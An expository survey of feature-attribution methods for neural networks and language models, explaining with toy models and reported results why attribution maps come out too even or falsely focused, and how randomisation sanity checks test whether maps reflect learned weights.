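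Averaging over attention heads can flatten a map further. Each layer of a transformer has several heads with separate attention weights. If four heads each put all their attention on a different one of four tokens, their average puts 0.25 on every token. Heads can also be irrelevant to the question. Bousselham and colleagues note that some heads in vision-language models focus on text, and that including their gradients adds noise to a map of the image. Their method weights each head by how much more it responds to the image than to the text. Together with the weighting of words, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 9.16 to 96.12 on questions about photographs whose relevant regions were known.

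### Even attention and uneven dependence

Attention weights determine how much of each position's information enters an average, but not what that information is. Suppose a model rates the four-word review "a truly terrible film" by averaging one number per word, with an attention weight of 0.25 on each. If the numbers are 0, 0, −12 and 0, the output is −3, and all of it comes from "terrible".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, tested how much six text classifiers needed uneven attention. Each classifier used a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position. An attention layer then took a weighted average of the hidden states. They trained one version of each classifier normally and another with all attention weights equal. The table gives the F1 scores, which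 account for both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

| Task | Average length in tokens | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: world or business | 36 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |
| Posts: baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 19 | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 179 | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
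| Type of anaemia | 2,188 | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 1,858 | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |

On the first three tasks, uniform attention lowered the score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the two topic tasks could not help decide whether attention explains a prediction, because the classifiers hardly relied on attention. Scores fell most on hospital discharge summaries, which are also by far the longest texts. In a text of 1,858 tokens, uniform attention gives each position a weight of about 0.05%.

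The classifiers with uniform attention almost certainly depended on some words more than others. A topic classifier could hardly distinguish baseball from hockey if "the" mattered as much as "goalie". The earlier layers can give an important word a large effect on its hidden state, as with "terrible". They can also copy information about the word into the hidden states of other positions, so the attention weight on a position is not a weight on the word at that position.

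Another of Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments supports this explanation. They replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, without passing information between positions. With uniform attention weights, this layer's F1 score for diabetes was only 0.404, compared with 0.706 for the BiLSTM. So the BiLSTM seems to do much of what uneven attention would otherwise have done. When they gave the word-by-word layer the attention weights that a normal BiLSTM classifier had learned, its score rose to 0.753. Learned attention can therefore contain useful information about individual words, at least in tasks that need it.

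*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) had earlier compared the ranking of words by attention with their ranking by gradients, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Average values ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for BiLSTM text classifiers, depending on the task and class, and from 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that processed each word separately before averaging. This difference would be expected if mixing between positions weakens the link between attention and words, but it does not directly measure error, since gradients can also be misleading.

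### Token attributions in language models

Current language models generate an answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. An attribution map for the whole answer therefore has to combine many predictions, and combining them can also spread importance too widely.

One way a method can spread importance evenly is by adding up the maps for all generated words. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses the example of translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Suppose each French word depended only on its English counterpart. Each of the four maps would then have a single non-zero score, but their sum would be even. The sum would correctly show that the whole translation depended equally on all four English words, but it would be wrong as an explanation of "noir", which depended only on "black".

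A map for one generated token has the opposite problem, because much of the importance may lie outside the part of the input the reader cares about. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to short answers that OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, gave to 120 factual questions. On average, the question received only 25% of the total absolute score, the model's own earlier output 29%, and the general instructions at the start 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens that separate the parts of a conversation, much of it to the marker that opens the text.

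These figures show that importance is spread over several groups of tokens, but not how evenly it is spread within each group. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed and attributed the prediction only to the prompt, the totals changed, and so did about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens.

The scores were also far from complete. With 200 steps along the path of integrated gradients, the median discrepancy between their sum and the change in output was 47%. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks, and this choice can switch abruptly along the path, which changes the output in a way the gradient doesn't capture. Holding the choice of experts fixed reduced the discrepancy to 17%. The discrepancy isn't visible in the shares, because they always add up to 100%. Even so, for 91% of the predictions tested, removing tokens in the order of their scores lowered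 the model's output faster than removing them in random order. As with RISE, a map can rank features usefully even if its shares are hard to interpret.

A method that ignores the generated tokens can spread importance evenly over the prompt when the answer actually depends much more on some parts than others. Suppose a prompt contains four sentences: "Ana has 3 apples. The shop is blue. She buys 4 more. It is Tuesday." The model first writes "3 + 4 = 7" and then "Ana has 7 apples." The equation depends equally on the two sentences with numbers. The final answer depends mostly on the equation, with a weight of 0.92, and has a direct weight of 0.02 on each of the four prompt sentences. A method that keeps only these direct weights assigns 25% of the importance to each sentence, including the one about the colour of the shop.

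Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that many existing methods make this omission. Their method, CAGE, treats every sentence as a point in a graph and multiplies the weights along each route from the prompt to the answer. In the example, the first sentence receives 0.02 directly and 0.92 × 0.5 through the working, for a total of 0.48. The third sentence also receives 0.48, while the two irrelevant ones keep 0.02 each. Before multiplying, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the weights for each generated sentence to add up to 1. Because it removes negative scores, it cannot show that a sentence made the answer less likely.

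Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the importance was within 50% of an equal share among the relevant sentences. With a method that removes one sentence at a time, average coverage for the language model Llama 3 8B rose from 26% to 44% when CAGE included the indirect routes. CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons across four models and five attribution methods, though it made almost no difference to integrated gradients on one model.

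A perfectly even map can get full coverage on this measure, which seriously weakens it as evidence about even maps. In the apple problem, two of the four sentences are relevant, so an equal share for each is 50%, and any share from 25% to 75% counts as covered. A perfectly even map gives every sentence 25%, so it covers both relevant sentences even though it gives the irrelevant ones just as much importance. The same happens in any prompt where at least half the sentences are relevant. Walker and Ewetz report no average score above 64%.

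Their deletion tests are more informative because they run the model. These tests remove prompt sentences from highest score to lowest and record how quickly the original answer becomes less likely. CAGE did better than the corresponding method without indirect routes in all 80 comparisons that Walker and Ewetz report for the three datasets in their main results. The average improvement was 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two datasets. Indirect influence clearly matters, but they did not measure how even the maps were before or after including it.

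## What assumptions built into a method add, and what they cost

A method can also return an even map because it has too little evidence to tell the features apart. Each run of the model with some features removed gives one equation about the scores. If there are fewer independent equations than features, many maps fit the evidence equally well, and the method's built-in assumptions determine which one it returns.

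### Three queries about four features

Suppose a method assumes that the output falls by the sum of the removed features' scores. It makes three queries about Model A, f(x) = 3·x₁. It removes all four features, then x₁ and x₂, then x₁ and x₃. The output drops by 3 each time, so

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ = 3

a₁ + a₂ = 3

a₁ + a₃ = 3

Every map of the form (t, 3 − t, 3 − t, t − 3) satisfies all three equations. A fourth query helps only if its result doesn't already follow from the first three. Removing x₂ and x₄ together would add nothing, because the first and third equations already imply a drop of 0. Removing x₁ alone would determine t.

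Without a fourth query, the method needs a rule for choosing t. Many linear algebra programs return the fit with the smallest sum of squared scores. Here that sum is t² + 3(3 − t)², which is lowest at t = 2.25 and gives the map (2.25, 0.75, 0.75, −0.75). The three inert features receive half of the total absolute score, and x₄ appears to have lowered the output. Minimizing the sum of absolute scores instead, |t| + 3|3 − t|, gives t = 3 and the correct map, (3, 0, 0, 0).

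For Model B, f(x) = 0.75·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄), the same queries produce drops of 3, 1.5 and 1.5. The maps that fit these drops have the form (t, 1.5 − t, 1.5 − t, t). Least squares now gives the correct even map, but the sum of absolute values is 3 for every t from 0 to 1.5, so minimizing that sum doesn't select a single map.

| Rule for choosing among the fits | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares | 2.25, 0.75, 0.75, −0.75 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
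| Smallest sum of absolute values | 3, 0, 0, 0 | Tie, including 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5, 0, 0, 1.5 |
| Correct map | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

A program that uses the second rule might report (1.5, 0, 0, 1.5) for Model B, as if two of its features did nothing. Squaring penalises large scores more heavily. A single score of 3 gets a penalty of 9, while four scores of 0.75 get a total penalty of 2.25. With absolute values, the penalty is 3 in both cases. The second rule works on Model A because it penalises positive and negative scores that cancel, but Model B's fits contain no such scores when t is between 0 and 1.5.

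Different assumptions also produce different maps in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Grouping features and limiting their number

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, uses two assumptions to reduce the number of unknowns in an image. It first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels. With 50 superpixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50 scores to estimate instead of 50,176. LIME then looks for a linear function g that minimises

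sum over variants z of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

while using at most K superpixels, where π(z) is the weight for closeness to the original. Checking every possible set of K superpixels would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of absolute coefficients, and then refit the selected ones by least squares.

When a method groups features, a few queries can be enough. If it treats x₁ and x₂ as one group and x₃ and x₄ as another, the first two queries about Model A determine the groups' scores, which are 3 and 0. But a heatmap colours every member of a group alike, so the inert feature x₂ looks as important as x₁. Similarly, if a superpixel in an image contains both a watermark and some sky, the sky would look as important as the watermark.

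The limit K can also make a map look focused when the model relies on its features evenly. With K = 2, LIME has to give two of Model B's four equally important features a score of zero, however many variants it tests.

### Sparse regression over a language model's context

Language models often answer questions from long documents, and testing every sentence separately requires one run of the model per sentence. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by assuming that only a few sentences matter. Its method removes random sets of sentences, records the probability p that the model would still give its original answer, and converts p to y = ln(p/(1 − p)). It then fits a linear function by minimising

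(1/2m) × sum over m runs of (y − b − w·v)² + λ × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

Here v lists which sentences are present, b is a constant and the weights w are the scores. The penalty λ, set to 0.01, makes many weights exactly zero. In one example, the method used 32 runs to score 98 sentences of an article about Antarctica, and two sentences accounted for most of the effect. Ordinary regression could not have determined 98 scores from 32 equations.

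Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether the assumption was realistic. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the statement by a factor of at least two. In news summaries and question answering, the number of relevant sentences was usually small even when the context was long. But this test removes one sentence at a time, so it can miss facts that the context states twice, just as single removals miss duplicated columns.

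Their other evidence concerns fidelity more directly. The sparse fit needed fewer runs than ordinary least squares to predict the effects of removals it had not seen. Comparing predicted effects with actual ones can reveal a false focus in a map. For example, the map (1.5, 0, 0, 1.5) for Model B predicts that removing x₁ will lower the output by 1.5, but the actual drop is 0.75.

In tests on three collections of questions and news articles with two language models, ContextCite matched or outperformed attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time, using 32 runs. The tests measured how much the answer's probability fell without the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. Sparsity therefore improves the scores as well as making the list tidier.

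Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid instructions in documents to manipulate the model's answer. ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time. This helps detect attacks, but the test is easy for a sparse method because a single passage caused the change. An answer that summarises fifty equally important sentences would be harder to attribute.

Assumptions other than sparsity can also reduce the number of runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) assumes a form of stability, and studies how many runs are needed to approximate the effect of removing each passage, with a mathematical guarantee.

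### Smooth masks of limited area

Another approach searches directly for a small part of an image that is enough to produce the output. A mask m assigns each pixel a value from 0 (blurred) to 1 (kept). In 2017, Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi proposed choosing the mask that maximises

f(masked image) − λ × (sum of the mask's values) − β × (roughness of the mask)

The second term favours small masks and the third favours smooth ones. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) points out that output, area and roughness have no common unit, so it is unclear what a particular choice of λ and β means.

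The two small models show how a small change in λ can turn a blank map into an even one. This example ignores roughness and assumes that a mask value of 0 removes a feature. With λ = 1, keeping x₁ in Model A adds 3 to the output and incurs a penalty of 1, so the mask is correctly (1, 0, 0, 0). In Model B, each feature adds only 0.75 and incurs the same penalty, so the mask is blank. With λ = 0.5, the mask for Model A stays the same, but the mask for Model B becomes (1, 1, 1, 1).

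Fong and colleagues remove the need for λ by fixing the mask's area. For each of several areas, they find the smooth mask that gives the highest output, then report the smallest area whose mask gives an output at least as high as the original image does. A quarter of the features is enough in Model A, but the mask has to keep all of them in Model B, so the area correctly indicates that Model B's evidence is spread out.

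A mask of any smaller area would be misleading for Model B. If the mask must keep half the features, all six possible pairs give an output of 1.5, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Fong and colleagues tried areas only up to 80%, so their procedure as run could not have shown that a classifier needed the whole image. Duplicate features cause a similar problem. If a model outputs the maximum of three equal features, the smallest sufficient mask keeps only one, although all three play the same role.

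The smoothness requirement improves the picture and also restricts the search, which otherwise tends to find strange patterns that exploit weaknesses of the network, as adversarial attacks do. Fong and colleagues prevent this by building each mask from soft-edged discs, which limits how quickly its values can change. As with the flat rule, the drawback is that the map can't isolate very fine details.

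Fong and colleagues' main numerical test was the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a map lies inside an object that people have labelled. On PASCAL photographs, using the network VGG16, their method succeeded 88.0% of the time, compared with 86.6% for Grad-CAM, 76.3% for plain gradients and 69.6% for always pointing at the centre of the image. The test measures agreement with people's labels, so a map that correctly showed a classifier relying on the background would fail.

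The masks have some built-in fidelity, because we can check from the classifier's output that the kept region is enough. In one example, however, keeping about 15% of a picture of a porcupine gave a higher score than the whole picture. The optimisation had found a higher-scoring image, which is not quite the same as finding what the classifier used in the original.

### When smoothing removes real structure

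Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) provide clearer evidence that a better-looking map can be less faithful. Many image classifiers shrink their internal grids by applying a filter at every second position. The filter then applies different weights to different positions, which produces a checkerboard pattern in gradient maps taken from inside the network.

They tried three ways of removing the pattern. The first changed only the backward pass, averaging each gradient over four slightly shifted copies. The second averaged over shifted inputs in the forward pass, which also changed the classifier's predictions. The third trained replacement layers to imitate the originals while shrinking the grid more smoothly. These layers hardly affected accuracy, which fell from 76.15% to 76.05% for one network.

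Herdt and colleagues measured fidelity with the deletion test and its reverse, the insertion test, which restores pixels to a blurred image in order from highest attribution score to lowest. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. The table gives the changes for the attribution method DeepLIFT, averaged across networks and internal layers.

| Change | Insertion score | Deletion score |
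|---|---|---|
| Replacement layers | 2.1% higher | 11.8% higher |
| Averaged backward pass | 0.8% higher | 16.2% higher |
| Averaged forward pass | 7.0% lower | 44.2% higher |

The maps were smoother, but the deletion scores were worse in all three cases. Two insertion scores improved, but too little to outweigh this. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network may depend on some pixels more than others because of the way it skips positions. If so, the checkerboard was partly correct, and smoothing made the maps more even than the network's actual dependence on the pixels.

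### Penalising information

An information bottleneck limits how much a network can learn from each part of the image. In the version that Karl Schulz and colleagues proposed in 2020, the method replaces each value R in one internal layer with a mixture of R and random noise ε:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

It then chooses a λ between 0 and 1 for each value so as to minimise

prediction error + β × (information about R that remains in Z)

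The map measures information in bits, so it can show how many bits each region supplied. The calculation gives an upper bound on the total information that gets through. If the map assigns a region almost zero bits and the prediction stays the same, the network evidently did not need that region.

For small values of λ, the information penalty grows with λ². Letting a little information through from each of two equally useful features is therefore penalised less than letting twice as much through from one. Like least squares, this penalty favours an even split where the Lasso would penalise both options equally. If β is too high, the map is blank, and if it is too low, nearly everything gets through. As with the first kind of mask, whoever sets β has to decide how much prediction error to accept for a smaller explanation.

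### Entropy-regularised integrated gradients

The Lasso and area limits discourage spreading, but a method can also encourage it. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) follows the same path from the reference input to the actual input as integrated gradients. At each step, it divides the change in output among the features according to weights wᵢ that add up to 1. If gᵢ is the gradient for feature i, the method chooses the weights that maximise

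−(w₁ ln w₁ + … + wₙ ln wₙ)

subject to w₁g₁² + … + wₙgₙ² ≥ γ

The first line is the entropy of the weights, so the method spreads importance as evenly as possible. The second requires enough of the weight to go to features with large gradients. The solution is

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / [exp(g₁²/τ) + … + exp(gₙ²/τ)]

where the temperature τ depends on γ. In practice, Myana and colleagues set τ directly, usually to 3. A low temperature concentrates the weights on the largest gradients. At a very high temperature, all the weights approach 1/n, and the method becomes equal division.

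With τ = 3, the map for Model B is even, which is correct. For Model A, x₁ has a squared gradient of 9 and the others have 0, so the map is (2.61, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13). The inert features together receive 13% of the total, and this share grows with the size of the input. In an image of 50,176 pixels where one pixel has a gradient of 3 and the rest have none, the decisive pixel would receive 0.04%, though it would still rank first, as in RISE.

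The result also depends on the scale of the output. Doubling Model A's output raises x₁'s share from 87% to more than 99.99%, although the model still uses the same feature. A temperature that works for one classifier may therefore be too high or too low for another.

Myana and colleagues tested the method on eleven image classifiers. Compared with the next-best method, it improved localisation, the overlap between the map and the labelled object, by about 24% on average. It also improved stability by a factor of about 47. Fidelity hardly changed. It was 0.44% better on average than the strongest alternative on ImageNet photographs and 0.40% worse on pictures of pets.

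The table gives results for ViT-Base, one of the ImageNet classifiers. The second method weights features by their squared gradients without the entropy term, and the last uses the entropy-regularised weights but gives each one back the sign of its gradient.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) | Noise score (higher is better) |
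|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.535 | 0.649 | 0.054 | 7.2 |
| Squared-gradient weights | 0.692 | 0.494 | 0.007 | 10.2 |
| Entropy-regularised weights | 0.693 | 0.490 | 0.120 | 19.3 |
| Entropy-regularised weights with signs | 0.412 | 0.748 | 0.184 | 12.0 |

The entropy term increased overlap with the object more than sixteenfold but left insertion and deletion almost unchanged. Myana and colleagues note that these two tests depend only on the order of the scores, so improvements in the scores' sizes don't affect the results. The signed version had the best overlap and the worst fidelity, which suggests that overlap is a poor substitute for fidelity. Positive and negative contributions from the background cancelled, which made the object stand out, but the deletion test showed that the classifier still responded to some of the faded pixels.

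The noise score is −log₁₀ of the estimated variance of the noise in the map. A perfectly even map has zero noise variance, so its noise score is infinite. Dividing every attribution value in a map by 10 also raises the noise score by 2, without changing each value's share of the total. When Myana and colleagues raised the temperature, the noise score kept improving, while fidelity and localisation peaked at intermediate temperatures.

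Much of the improvement in stability comes from measuring the absolute change in the map, which favours evenly spread scores. On a measure that accounts for the map's size, the method was 1.4 to 13 times as stable as the next-best one on ImageNet, but it was the least stable of the six methods compared on one of the pet classifiers. Even this measure can reward evenness, since adding a stable constant to every score makes the map larger without making it change more.

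The entropy-regularised method did better in a test on artificial pictures of birds, where researchers can remove individual parts, such as the beak, and see how the classifier reacts. It was 3.4% better on average than the next-best method at identifying a complete set of important parts while avoiding parts that the classifier ignored. It was within 1.5% of the best method at ranking the parts correctly. The method may therefore improve fidelity slightly, but by far less than it improves stability and reduces noise.

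### Defaulting to evenness or inventing a focus

If neither the evidence nor the method distinguishes between features, the map can only be even or arbitrary. Suppose the only query removes all four features and lowers the output by 3, and the method's rule treats all features alike, so swapping two scores never makes a map better or worse. If exactly one map is best, swapping any two of its scores must give the same map, so all the scores must be equal. This is why minimizing the sum of squares and maximizing entropy both give (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75). Minimizing the sum of absolute values gives no single answer, because every way of dividing 3 into non-negative scores is equally good.

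A stronger preference for short explanations keeps a method from spreading importance evenly by default, but it can make the evidence look concentrated when it isn't. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes a method that traces a statement in a long conversation back to its sources. At each step, the method keeps at most the three highest-scoring earlier turns, then drops any that score below 85% of the highest.

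The second rule clearly helped on Tang and colleagues' data. They compared the method's links with reference links using an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. When the scores came from average attention weights, keeping the top three turns gave an F1 of 0.490 without the 85% rule and about 0.736 with it. Language models produced the reference links, and people checked a sample. These links record where the information came from, but not which turns would have changed the statement if removed, so the improvement is not direct evidence of fidelity.

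The 85% rule also does not help when the scores are even. If twenty earlier turns had the same score, none of the three selected turns would fall below 85% of the highest, so the method would report those three as the sources and leave out the other seventeen.

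## Whether a map's structure comes from what the model learned

The structure of a map that concentrates importance on a few features may have nothing to do with what the model learned, even though such a map looks more informative than an even one. The structure can come from the learned weights, the architecture, the input or the explanation method. In the table, each of these sources gives x₁ 100% of the importance, with a reference input of all zeros.

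| Source of the structure | Model | Input | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | Weighted sum of four features, with learned weights (3, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Integrated gradients |
| Architecture | Network with a connection to x₁ only | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Integrated gradients |
| Input | Any weighted sum in which x₁ has a non-zero weight | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Integrated gradients |
| Explanation method | Model B, with a weight of 0.75 on each feature | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Linear fit limited to one feature, with ties going to x₁ |

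Replacing the weights with random ones helps tell these cases apart. In the first row, the importance would spread over all four features. In the second and third, all of it would stay on x₁. In the fourth, another feature might replace x₁, but the map would stay just as concentrated.

The maps in the second and third rows are correct, because only x₁ contributed to the output. They would mislead only someone who took them as evidence of what the model learned in training.

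### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their parameter randomisation test compares a trained network's maps with those of the same network after random weights replace the learned ones. The cascading version randomises layers cumulatively, from the output layer down to the input. Another version randomises a single layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

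The data randomisation test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can't have learned how images relate to their correct labels, so its maps should differ from those of a normally trained network. If a method's maps stay the same in either test, they can't help a developer find out what the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and by two measures of visual similarity. One was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images. The other compared edge directions in the maps.

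The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, one using random weights and the other using a network that had memorised random labels. The maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the weights were random. In the random-label test, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the scores kept their sign. In an ImageNet classifier, the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomization fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The absolute scores stayed correlated, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. Shares also discard the sign, so comparing them would miss much of the change.

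### Edges and untrained filters

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a model nor training data. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps that most resembled the edge detector's output, and were also the least sensitive to randomisation.

They explain the resemblance with a network that applies one small filter across an image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Take the pixels (1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5) from a longer row that continues with the same values on both sides. At each position, an untrained filter computes twice the left neighbour minus the right neighbour. The result is positive everywhere except at the two pixels beside the edge, where it is 2 × 1 − 5 = −3 and the ReLU blocks it. The gradient for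 the eight pixels is

(1, 1, −1, −1, 2, 2, 1, 1)

The map is even away from the edge and uneven near it. A different filter would produce different values, but pixels well inside a uniform region would still have equal gradients, because the same ReLUs are active around each of them. Both the even and the uneven parts of the map therefore follow the image.

A map that looks like an edge drawing can still depend on the network's weights, so appearance alone can't show whether a method fails the randomisation test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) proposes a method that produces such maps, and tests it on 100 photographs by randomising all the network's parameters. Maps made before and after randomisation had an average correlation of only 0.28, and their highlighted regions overlapped by 4%.

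Adebayo and colleagues accept that a map that survives randomisation may still reveal something about the architecture's inductive bias, even though it doesn't depend on the learned weights. Other researchers have used networks with random initial weights to remove noise from a single image or fill in its missing parts, without any other training data. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using such a map only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

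### Locating objects without training

The inductive bias of a convolutional network can be strong enough to locate objects without training. In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) gave photographs to a ResNet-50 with random weights. Its last convolutional layer produces a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 values at each position. They summed the values at each position, kept the positions with above-average sums and used these to predict a box around the object. A prediction counted as correct if the overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes was at least half of their combined area, counting the overlap once.

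The summed grid is not strictly an attribution map, because it does not explain any particular output. But Grad-CAM builds its maps from the same kind of grid, so the result shows how much structure is available before training. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on ImageNet and on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

| Source of the box | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
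| Whole image | 38.8 | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 51.9 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 48.2 | 41.8 |
| ResNet-50 with arctan instead of ReLU, untrained | 36.6 | 18.1 |
| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet | 50.9 | 48.6 |
| Vision transformer, untrained | 40.5 | 31.9 |

The natural way to read an even map is as marking the whole image. The untrained ResNet improved on this baseline by 72% as much as the trained one did on ImageNet, and by 88% as much on the bird images. Someone who saw the untrained network's heatmap centred on a bird might well conclude that the network had learned to recognise birds.

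The untrained vision transformer's maps can't have been simply flat, because on the birds they scored 12.8 points better than marking the whole image. On ImageNet they were only 1.7 points better. It is harder to tell how far they were from flat, because the procedure keeps every position above the average, even one that is only 1% above it. It would keep no positions from an exactly even map.

Cao and Wu suggest that backgrounds have less texture than objects, so ReLUs output zero there more often, especially in deep networks. Removing most of the ResNet's layers did reduce accuracy, as did replacing ReLU with arctan. But exact zeros are not necessary, since softplus, a smooth alternative to ReLU that never outputs zero, gave 51.0% on ImageNet and 51.6% on the birds.

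Training mattered more for class activation mapping, which weights the 2,048 values by their importance for a class. Without training, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 52.9% to 33.8%, which is lower than the accuracy from marking the whole image. So whether a method shows what a network learned depends partly on which layers it uses.

### Watermarks and bright pixels

The input can have a similar effect in trained networks. In a 2019 example, relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures that a classifier sorted into horses and cars. The watermark was more common in one class, so researchers concluded from the map that the classifier was using it as a shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the map would have looked different if the watermark had been useless to the classifier.

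They trained convolutional networks to distinguish 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 pictures of dogs, in three settings:

- Confounded: a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- Balanced: the same watermark on half of each class.
- No watermark: none in the training images.

The networks trained in the confounded setting used the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture, was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones.

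Clark and colleagues then made two versions of each test image, one with the watermark and one without. They divided the average absolute score inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. With five attribution methods, this ratio was typically about 1 without the watermark and 2 with it, in all three settings.

The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method, while the training setting (confounded or balanced) explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was therefore almost useless for identifying which networks had learned the shortcut. An edge detector also gave the watermarked area more importance when the watermark was present. An even map would always have a ratio of 1, so it would not falsely suggest a shortcut in the balanced setting but would miss the real one in the confounded setting.

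The training setting mattered more, explaining up to 33% of the variance, when the comparison included networks that had never seen the watermark. These networks' maps gave the watermark the most importance, which may be partly correct because an unfamiliar watermark can disturb a classifier. The networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 on unmarked images to 0.87 on balanced ones.

Clark and colleagues next repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so 0 stood for the brightest colour and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and accuracy changed little. Yet with two of the methods, the watermark now lowered the ratio in every setting, and with integrated gradients it did so in the confounded and balanced settings. These methods seem to respond largely to the size of the numbers that encode the pixels.

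Integrated gradients maps can keep some of their structure when a model's weights are randomised, partly because the method multiplies by each feature's distance from its reference value, which does not depend on the weights. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the cascading test without this factor. The maps of an image classifier then looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original maps was almost half as high as with the factor. However, the method is no longer complete without it.

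In a text classifier, the maps changed whether or not they included the factor. A token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers that represent it. Positive and negative scores partly cancel in that sum, so little of the input's structure remains in the map.

The watermark study is stronger evidence that highlighted features are a poor way to detect shortcuts than that the maps misdescribe the networks. A network trained in the balanced setting may respond to the watermark to cancel its effect on the image of the animal underneath. Its output would then depend on the watermark even though the watermark does not predict the class. Clark and colleagues also used absolute scores, which hide changes of sign, and tested only one type of convolutional network.

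### Structure from the propagation rule

Some methods lose information about the model because of how they pass relevance backwards. For example, suppose a network has two neurons per layer. At each step back, the left neuron passes 80% of its relevance to the left neuron below and 20% to the right one, while the right neuron passes 70% to the left and 30% to the right. If all the relevance starts at the left output neuron, which stands for "cat", the split after three layers is 77.8% to 22.2%. If it starts at the right one, which stands for "dog", the split is 77.7% to 22.3%, so the map is uneven but almost the same for both classes.

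The same fault can produce an even map. If the first neuron passes on 60% and 40%, and the second passes on 40% and 60%, the split after three layers is 50.4% to 49.6% for "cat" and the reverse for "dog".

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) prove in *When Explanations Lie* that, under mild conditions, rules that pass back only positive relevance converge in this way as the number of layers grows. For one photograph, relevance propagation with such a rule produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The learned weights of the early layers still shape these maps, but the last layers, which decide between the classes, have almost no influence. Of the modified backpropagation methods Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem, because it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other.

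SplitLRP, a recent method, has a similar weakness. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which introduced it, reports that its maps still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of an image classifier were replaced with random ones.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) proposes calculating a map for every possible label and letting the labels compete for each pixel, which removes less relevant pixels. This helps existing methods pass the randomisation tests.

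### Objections to the randomisation test

A method can also do badly on the test for reasons other than ignoring the model. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to starting the randomisation at the output layer. The lower layers keep their learned weights, so a feature they do not respond to stays irrelevant however random the layers above become. Skip connections also carry part of the signal past a randomised layer unchanged.

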